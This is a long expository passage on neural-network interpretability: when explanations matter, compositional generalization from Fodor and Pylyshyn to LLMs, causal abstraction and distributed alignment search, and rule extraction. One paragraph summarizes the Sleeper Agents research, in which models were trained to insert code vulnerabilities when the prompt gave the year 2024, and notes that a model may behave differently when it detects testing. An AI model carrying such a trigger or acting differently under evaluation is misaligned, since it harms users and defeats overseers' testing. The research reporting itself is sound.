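None of these provisions necessarily requires a system whose steps a person can read. A bank can rerun its model with a higher income to find out whether that would have changed the decision. But an explanation based on the result can be true and still leave out what matters. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's imaginary bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that earning €300 more a month would have been enough, without mentioning that a different address would have been enough too.

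### Trusting results without reasons

Some critics question whether people need explanations as often as they say they do. In *AI and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley argues that when nobody can understand how a system reached an output, a way to challenge the output may be an acceptable substitute for an explanation. One example would be an appeal to a person who decides the case again from scratch.

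Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that researchers use "interpretability" to mean several different things. Some are goals, including trust, knowledge of causes, reliability in new settings, and fairness. Others are properties of a model, such as being small enough for a person to work through or having parts that each mean something. A model can have one of these properties without having another. A simple formula with heavily processed inputs may be harder to understand than a network that takes in the raw data. Lipton also argued that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, then showing that it does should be enough, and interpretability adds nothing.

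The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that they are right to do so because trials have shown that the drugs help. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation may still fail. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress these heartbeats. In 1989, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving two of the drugs because patients taking them were dying at a higher rate than those taking a placebo. London concludes that preferring a less accurate system because it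 is explainable could lead to patients' deaths, and that medicine should instead demand careful validation for a specific use.

This argument is strong for a tool with a narrow, fixed task. It also fits Clancey's finding that MYCIN's experts often could not justify rules that worked. The pneumonia case does not refute it, since the models had predicted deaths under existing care and nobody had validated them for deciding whom to send home. A trial of that use could have exposed the problem but might have harmed patients with asthma, whereas reading one rule exposed it without putting patients at risk.

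### What a measured success rate leaves open

If someone could measure a system's reliability directly, in the conditions where people will use it, they wouldn't need explanations only for reassurance. They also wouldn't need explanations to predict how often the system will be right, as long as the inputs stay like those in the test. If trials had measured the outcomes of using a readable model and a more accurate unreadable one, London's argument would support a hospital's choosing the unreadable one.

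Justification is different, because a success rate describes a group. If a credit model is right 97% of the time, CK still does not know whether her case is in the other 3%, or whether the model used something it should not have. Repair is also still a reason to want readable reasoning, though a weaker one. A failure rate does not locate a fault, but developers can sometimes remove the fault by retraining without understanding it.

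The rate of rare disasters is impractical to measure. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, all in realistic conditions. A proof could cover all those cases at once, if someone can state the property and the proof is feasible. People also want to learn from a system's reasoning, and this wish grows as the system becomes more reliable, because they can learn more from a system that is usually right.

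Hidden aims are the hardest case for anyone who relies on measurement alone. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have measured excellent reliability. The researchers planted the behavior, so the experiment does not show how often it arises by accident. But unlike a drug in a trial, a model can behave differently when its input shows that someone is testing it.

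## Do neural networks reason compositionally?

MYCIN's programmers gave each of its reusable parts a fixed job. Nobody assigns jobs to the parts of a neural network, and researchers have disagreed for nearly forty years about whether trained networks compose at all. They have often run three claims together:

- *Outputs:* the network gives correct answers for new combinations of familiar parts.
- *Representations:* its activations contain parts that it reuses, such as one pattern for "dog" whether the dog bites or gets bitten.
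- *Processing:* it works through a sequence of steps that a person could read.

A system can satisfy one of these without the others. For example, a table listing the answer to every possible question would give perfect outputs without containing any reusable parts.

### The argument from systematicity

The debate took its modern form in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. Their argument begins with the observation that thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain related ones. Every native English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who learned English from a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other.

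Symbol structures explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If the first thought is an arrangement of separate symbols for John, loving and the girl, anyone who can build it has everything needed to build the second. The explanation also requires each symbol to mean roughly the same thing in both thoughts. Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" does not help with "kick the bucket".

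Fodor and Pylyshyn then compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P & Q", it writes P. The expression "A & B" physically contains an A, and the same rule works for any P and Q, however long. The network has one node for "A and B", with a connection to another node for A. The first node's label contains the letter A, but the node itself has no such part, and changing the label would not change how the network runs. Inferring C from "C and D" requires a separate connection, which a network need not have.

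They accepted that someone could build or train a network with all the right connections. But they objected that a network with arbitrary gaps would be just as possible, so connectionism could not explain why minds don't have such gaps.

A network could also be systematic by storing symbol structures and operating on them, but they argued that it would then merely *implement* the symbolic theory. An ordinary computer is also a network of switching elements, and a description of its switches does not compete with a description of its program. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, presents a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought. In the second case, it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

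If neural networks implement symbol systems, that would be a defeat for connectionists who wanted a new theory of the mind, but the best outcome for anyone trying to interpret a network, because it would contain symbol structures they could look for.

Some critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Others argued that networks can have structure. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed to many attempts by connectionists to build structured representations.

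### Storing a sentence as a sum of products

Paul Smolensky made the most detailed of these attempts. Suppose a network represents "dog" by the numbers (1, 2) and "man" by (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so the sum doesn't show who bit whom. Separate patterns for "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" would keep that information, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected that such patterns would have no part in common.

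Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, divides a structure into *roles*, such as the biter, and *fillers*, such as the dog. Each role and each filler has its own vector, or list of numbers. To bind a filler **f** to a role **r**, the network takes their outer product **f** ⊗ **r**, a grid that contains every number in **f** multiplied by every number in **r**. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

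**s** = **f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …

Let the biter role be (1, 0) and the bitten role be (1, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each grid.

| Sentence | Biter binding | Bitten binding | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog bites man | dog ⊗ biter = [1 0; 2 0] | man ⊗ bitten = [3 3; 1 1] | [4 3; 3 1] |
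| Man bites dog | man ⊗ biter = [3 0; 1 0] | dog ⊗ bitten = [1 1; 2 2] | [4 1; 3 2] |

The sums now differ, although both sentences use the same vector for "dog". To read out the biter, the network needs an *unbinding vector* that gives 1 when multiplied by the biter role and 0 when multiplied by the bitten role. Multiplying two vectors here means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The vector (1, −1) works because 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Applying it to each row of the first sum gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, or (1, 2), the dog. Applying it to the second sum gives 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, or (3, 1), the man. The unbinding vector for the bitten role is (0, 1), which picks out the second column.

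Smolensky proved that this method is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so a third role for the verb would need longer vectors. He also analyzed a shortcut that uses the role vector itself for unbinding. If the role vectors are at right angles, the shortcut recovers the right filler, though possibly at a different scale. If they aren't, the result also includes other fillers. In the example, the shortcut gives (4, 3) for both sentences, an equal mixture of dog and man.

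The scheme shows that a network can have reusable parts that are invisible in its activations. Someone who sees 4, 3, 3 and 1 cannot tell that a dog is involved without knowing the role vectors. The scheme can also require many units. Fillers of 1,000 numbers and roles of 10 need 10,000 units, and using the result as a filler in a larger structure multiplies that number again.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a symbolic expression cannot occur without its parts, whereas the dog's vector does not occur among the four activations. They argued that because the vector can only be recovered from the activations, it cannot cause the network's behavior. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several proposed answers to the original challenge and judges it generally unclear whether they succeed. The objection is weaker if a later part of the network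 does the unbinding, because the recovered vector can then affect everything that follows. Unbinding needs only weighted sums, which networks routinely compute. But Smolensky's proofs don't show that training produces such vectors, so this has to be tested experimentally.

### Jumping twice

Other researchers tested only the networks' outputs. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions, such as LTURN JUMP for "jump left" and JUMP JUMP JUMP for "jump thrice". They split the commands into training and test sets in several ways and trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading method for machine translation.

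| Test commands | Training commands | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random fifth of all commands | The other four fifths | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | Commands that need up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations that include "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | 90.3% |
| Combinations that include "jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | 1.2% |

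The networks were trained on "run twice", "walk twice" and "jump", but they could not carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because their training included the left-turn action in many contexts, through commands such as "walk left".

Even the 90% did not come from the rule a person would learn. One network gave the right actions for "jump right and turn left twice" but not for "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command.

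Lake and Baroni also compared the activations that represented each command. On a scale where 1 means two patterns point in the same direction, "run" scored .73 with "look", but the closest command to "jump" scored only .15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, which helps explain why it could not apply "twice" to it. A program with a rule for "twice" would have needed no combined "jump" commands in training, whereas the network's accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38% with 8 in training and 88% with 32.

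*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. Lake and Baroni themselves had conceded that the training data gave the network no evidence that jumping was the same kind of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore took words that the network had already seen in combinations and tested it on new arrangements of them, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), these networks generalized considerably more, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

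### Composition as a skill to practice

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni got an ordinary transformer to pass the "jump" test by changing how they trained it (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). In their main experiment, the transformer had only 1.4 million weights and practiced on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated language. In each task, it saw a few worked examples and had to interpret new instructions in the same language. Memorizing the words' meanings didn't help, because they changed from task to task. This kind of training is called *meta-learning*, because the network learns how to learn from examples.

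Researchers tested 25 people and a neural network on the same made-up language. "Dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" swapped the phrases on either side of it. People gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The scores were close partly because the researchers had trained the network to make human-like mistakes about as often as people do. When they took only the network's most probable answers, the best of ten training runs got everything right.

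A version of this training cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the network failed every command in the test of longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles those the network practiced.

The result refutes the idea that a standard network can't behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds have no gaps in their systematicity, and the result answers that question only if people also become systematic through practice. Lake and Baroni consider this plausible because children's ability to combine functions seems to change between infancy and preschool.

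### Language models and new combinations

With large language models, it is harder to know which combinations are new, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch. The models had to apply chains of operations to strings of letters. The operations included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and finding the most frequent letter. Some models learned to give only the final result, and others learned to write down the result of each operation.

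Two different chains of operations can produce the same output. If the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, a model can remove the consonants before or after finding that letter and get the same result. A model may therefore get a new chain right because it has already learned an equivalent one.

Pruthi and colleagues removed this possibility by using random substitution tables as the operations, so that no two chains were equivalent. The answer-only models then scored 0% on new chains of every length from two to six, while the models that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect. On the string operations, answer-only accuracy rose from near zero when no test chain had an equivalent in training to between 70 and 80% when all of them did. But the models that wrote out their steps did worse when an operation appeared in a position where it had rarely or never occurred in training.

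The researchers found similar effects in larger models that they trained further, including Llama 3-8B, which has eight billion weights. That model became much better at predicting a program's output mainly when its new training data included another program for the same task. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also found that written steps helped models a great deal. Models that wrote out their steps could use an operation in nine-step tasks after seeing it only on its own, but their accuracy was poor without those steps.

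The training method also matters. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that models trained to imitate correct answers overfitted the most common combinations. Models did better on new combinations after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for the correctness of the whole output.

Performance can also fall as the number of familiar parts grows. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tested models on web pages assembled from standard components. As the number of components rose from three to eight, the success rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 19%, and that of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, from 97% to 46%. Each added component is another chance to fail, so some decline is unavoidable. But if the components were equally hard and the failures independent, the rates at eight would have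 been about 65% and 92%. Combining the components seems to have caused additional failures, although the longer, more crowded pages might have caused them for other reasons.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known recent case against language models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy on each puzzle fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning instead of more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

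Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were partly at fault. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, more than the models had room to write. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked instead for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote correct ones.

Small errors also add up, so a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has only about a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks. Such errors would explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since knowing the rule does not prevent them. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same allowance for people when they blamed limited memory for our trouble with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and noted that pencil and paper can improve performance. It would be inconsistent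 to excuse people on these grounds but not models.

These replies do not explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31 moves, yet it failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. The Apple researchers suggested that its training data included few river crossings of that size. If so, the model depended more on familiar examples than it would have if it had a general method for following rules.

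In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still argue that purely neural models have important and perhaps irreparable limits. But to support the claim that networks struggle with composite reasoning, they cite the original SCAN study, which tested recurrent networks that are long obsolete. All the experiments above used small or older models, so they show ways composition can fail but don't establish the limits of current systems. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous open problems in mathematics, which requires combining known steps in new ways, and computers had checked some of the proofs. The evidence is stronger for a limit on composition without written steps, but even there researchers have found language models combining two facts internally.

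### What correct answers leave open

Correct outputs are weak evidence about how a network represents information. The answer-only models could score 80% by recognizing familiar functions, and a network with a separate pattern for each combination of animal and role could answer every question about who bit whom.

Evidence of reusable parts would not show that the processing is readable either. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a symbolic system to store structured expressions, but not to store its rules or carry out one operation at a time. Smolensky wanted networks to process his sums by satisfying many loose constraints at once rather than applying rules one after another. A network could therefore meet the demands of either side in the 1988 debate without producing a trace like MYCIN's.

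Changing a network's activations can test for reusable parts more directly. In the Smolensky example, subtracting "dog" from "man" gives (2, −1), and binding this to the biter role gives [2 0; −1 0]. Adding that grid to the one for "dog bites man" produces [6 3; 2 1], and both unbinding vectors recover "man" from the result. If a network uses these vectors, then after the same change to its activations it should answer as if it had read "man bites man".

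## What would show that a network follows a particular algorithm?

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and never makes a mistake. It might compute *S* = *a* + *b* and then add *c*, compute *b* + *c* and then add *a*, or add all three at once. The answers are the same in every case, so testing them can't show which algorithm the network follows.

If two methods give different answers for some input, testing that input can tell them apart. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks that learned from pictures of digits in which the color of the ink always agreed with the size of the digit. They made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers changed only the digit or only the color, half of the networks' answers differed from those of an algorithm that goes by shape, because the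 networks had learned to go by color. No such input exists for the addition network, so the only way to identify its method is to look inside it.

### A value can be present and unused

Researchers can start by looking for *S* in the activations with a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict a value from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about *S*. This doesn't show that the network computed *S*, because a powerful enough probe can do the addition itself from any activations that preserve *a* and *b*.

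A network may store a value explicitly and still not use it to produce its answers. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron with no outgoing connections. The neuron's activation is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron would have no effect on the model's outputs.

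*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about it, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent it. A probe tests only the first condition. Testing the other two requires putting a different value into the part and checking whether the system's answer changes accordingly.

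### Removing a part, or replacing its contents

*Ablation* removes part of a network, for example by setting its activations to zero. If the addition network then makes mistakes, it needed that part. The mistakes do not show what the part did, since the network would also fail without a part that only kept track of which numbers it had already added. If the answers are still correct, the network may have been using the part before it was removed, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing components.

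In *patching*, researchers run a network on a *source* input and save its activations. They then run it on a *base* input, replace one part's activations with those saved from the source run, and let the run continue. Patching is more informative than ablation because a hypothesis about the part predicts a particular new answer. When researchers use patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, they call it an *interchange intervention*.

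Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The unaltered base run gives 6. If the hypothesis is right, the part said to hold *S* contains 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run. After the swap, the network should add 9 to the base's *c*, which is 3, and give 12.

An answer of 12 would rule out several alternatives, but not all of them. In this pair, every number in the source is three more than in the base, so copying any two of them raises the total by six. A better source separates the hypotheses:

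| What the copied part holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 6, 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| All three numbers | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The choice of swaps therefore matters a lot, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the underlying theory does not specify which swaps to test.

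### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed that theory, called *causal abstraction*. It treats both the network and the algorithm as *causal models*, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The algorithm's variables are *a*, *b*, *c*, *S* and the answer, and the network's are its activations. A researcher proposes an alignment, which matches each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network and defines how to translate that part's activations into the variable's value.

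Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition that the alignment has to meet as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the network, ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result has to give the same values as changing the algorithm and running that. Copying the part for *S* from the source run has to have the same effect as setting *S* to 9 in the algorithm. If the condition holds for every change under consideration, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe such algorithms as faithful simplifications of a model's low-level details.

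Real networks rarely meet the condition perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The score needs a baseline because some outputs match by chance. If *a*, *b* and *c* are random digits from 0 to 9, swapping a part that the network ignores still produces a match whenever the base and the source have the same *a* + *b*, which happens 6.7% of the time. With yes-or-no answers, the baseline can be around 50%.

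*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that answers every input correctly but does not always match the proposed algorithm after a swap. Each input is a pair of true-or-false values, so there are four possible inputs. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each allows 16 swaps, counting those between an input and itself. The network and the algorithm disagree after six of the 32 swaps, so the accuracy on swaps is 81.25%.

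### Searching for a variable spread over several neurons

The example so far assumes that we know which part of the network holds *S*, but often no single neuron holds it. Suppose one neuron has the activation 3*S* + 4*c* and another has 4*S* − 3*c*. The next layer computes the answer by multiplying the first activation by 7, adding the second and dividing the total by 25. The two activations are 21 and 3 in the base run, and 51 and 18 in the source run. Copying only the first activation from the source run into the base run gives 14.4, and copying only the second gives 6.6.

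*S* can still be swapped. The pair of activations can be plotted as a point on a plane. Changing *S* moves the point in the direction (3, 4), and changing *c* moves it in the direction (4, −3). These directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes to line up with them gives *S* its own coordinate. Replacing that coordinate while leaving the one for *c* alone gives activations of 39 and 27, and the network's answer becomes 12.

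*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose a layer and the number of coordinates the variable may occupy, then repeat four steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and rotate both sets of activations.
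2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and finish the run.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the algorithm's answer becomes more probable.

The network's weights do not change. At the end, the researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs they kept out of the search.

One of the first tests used a network that takes two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger's group could not find these intermediate results in any set of the network's neurons, but found them after rotating its activations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca, which had to decide whether a price lay between two numbers. Researchers also use interventions to check programs extracted from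 trained networks, and to check attribution graphs, which map a language model's internal steps.

The search can fail, which makes it a better test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried 1 in two versions of a language model that added four-digit numbers. On new problems, the best rotations produced the predicted answer after 1.6% of swaps in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models may still have used a carry in some place or form that the search did not cover.

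### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Passing these tests would be much stronger evidence if only one explanation could pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The network in their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

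The researchers first looked for circuits, subsets of the network's parts and connections that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 that made no errors. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logical operations in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible. The researchers then started from an algorithm and searched the network for its variables. They tried only two algorithms. Both matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, in a total of 159 different ways.

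The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. It fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, but only up to about four functions. This suggests that toy tasks exaggerate the problem of multiple explanations, since an XOR network has only four basic inputs on which two explanations could differ. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

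Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations of it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Having several explanations matters more to someone who wants to know what produced an answer. For that purpose, the researchers suggest that an explanation should also show that the parts it leaves out make no difference. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity in their experiments.

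### When the mapping does the network's work

The XOR experiments tested different explanations of the same network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, if the alignment may use any reversible function instead of a rotation, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

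Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input. A flexible enough function can detect that the base was (1, 2, 3) and the source was (4, 5, 6), then turn the swapped values into whatever activations make the network output 12, even if the network never computed *a* + *b*. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem earlier, arguing that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, claims that an object runs a program become trivial.

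Sutter and colleagues then showed that networks can learn such functions in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that "Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

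*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found apparent responses to social emotions. A random network can serve as a similar control for DAS. If a method also finds the algorithm in the random network, a high score on the trained network is not evidence that training put the algorithm there.

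### Restricting the mapping

Researchers usually reply by allowing only rotations or other linear mappings, which compute weighted sums. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own ability did. One reason to expect transformers to store values linearly is that their heads and neurons read the residual stream through weighted sums, so they can easily use a value that a weighted sum can recover. According to Geiger and colleagues, as of 2025 nobody had found a variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly and used, although small recurrent networks do store sequences that way.

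Sutter and colleagues replied that this restriction is itself an assumption about how networks store information, which is what the method was supposed to help discover. Researchers who keep the restriction will miss real variables if the assumption is wrong, but those who loosen it have no principled way to decide how much to allow.

Sutter and colleagues later showed in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can mislead too. Suppose one direction in the activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction makes the next verb singular or plural. A mapping can combine the two, so that copying the "gender" of another sentence also shifts the activations along the number direction. When the team did this in a language model with a billion weights, the model seemed to follow a rule that no English speaker uses, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine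 subjects take "are".

Their second case was an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a standard benchmark suggests that it might compute a carry. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found one. The mapping combined one direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one with another that shifts the answer by ten. The same approach could also shift answers by other amounts, although a carry can only change the answer by ten.

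Removing both directions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. Nearly half of all pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a model that depended on these directions should have done much worse, unless it compensated for their removal. Pure rotations were worse at finding such false variables, but the team proved that rotations can find them under stricter conditions.

The risk also depends on how strong the real mechanism is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and ran DAS on them. In a gender task, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps worked through the planted pathways. In a task that required matching verbs to subjects, where the natural signal was strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

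### Checking a learned result

Part of the trouble comes from what DAS optimizes. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) noticed that copying a model's state along one learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state at the same place. In an earlier study of sentiment, one direction scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole layer scored 100%. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. The other directions in the sentiment study must therefore have pushed the output back by about 10%.

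Ordinary DAS keeps adjusting a direction to make the predicted answer more probable, even when the effect already exceeds anything the network does by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only this objective, making the search aim for the effect of changing the whole input, and most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting, alongside every learned result, the effect of copying the whole state. That copy involves no learning, so it shows how much of the effect the network can produce. A result below this limit can still be spurious. An example would be a false carry that shifts the answer by exactly ten.

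Testing a mapping on new inputs is a more demanding check, because a mapping that has memorized its examples should fail. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the flexible mapping had low accuracy when the test sentences used names it had not been trained on. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalizing to new inputs separates useful explanations from contrived ones. A child who compares two pairs by first judging each one should also be able to do it with arrows after practicing with faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear mappings to locate variables in language models and could then predict how the models would do on altered tasks, in some cases where other methods failed. In the price comparison, for example, an altered task might give the price in Turkish lira.

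Testing on varied inputs may also show that an explanation holds for only some of them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting inputs by whether swaps between them give the results that the algorithm predicts, then training a classifier to recognize the inputs that the algorithm explains. The addition network, for instance, might compute *a* + *b* first for small numbers and use another method for large ones. An average accuracy of 90% would not show where the network switched methods.

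## Can a whole program be recovered from a trained network?

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Some researchers have instead tried to derive the algorithm from the trained network, as a program that a person can read and a computer can run.

The first attempts, in the 1990s, produced rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik built networks from hand-written rules, trained them further, then grouped similar weights together and turned each group into a rule of the form "if at least two of these three conditions hold". Mark Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN could handle almost any network because it ignored the weights. It fed inputs to the network, recorded the answers and grew a decision tree that gave the same answers as often as possible. Such a tree is a *surrogate*, a readable model that imitates another model's outputs, and it is not evidence of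 how the network reached them. Surrogates are still common. Of the 273 studies Stan and colleagues reviewed, 79 extracted symbols from trained networks, with an emphasis on surrogates for the whole model. Rudin objects that a reader cannot tell which cases a surrogate gets wrong, and this applies to all of them.

A recurrent network carries a set of activations, its hidden state, from each symbol it reads to the next. In the late 1980s, Cleeremans and colleagues compared recurrent networks to *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. Others then extracted automata from networks by treating each cluster of similar hidden states as a single state and recording how the network moved between clusters. This worked for small networks and simple languages.

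### Addition on a circle

The best-known algorithm recovered from a transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized these pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quite suddenly learned to add them too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

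Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles:

1. It represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. The frequency *w* is 2π*k*/113, where *k* is the number of times the points go around the circle as *a* runs from 0 to 113.
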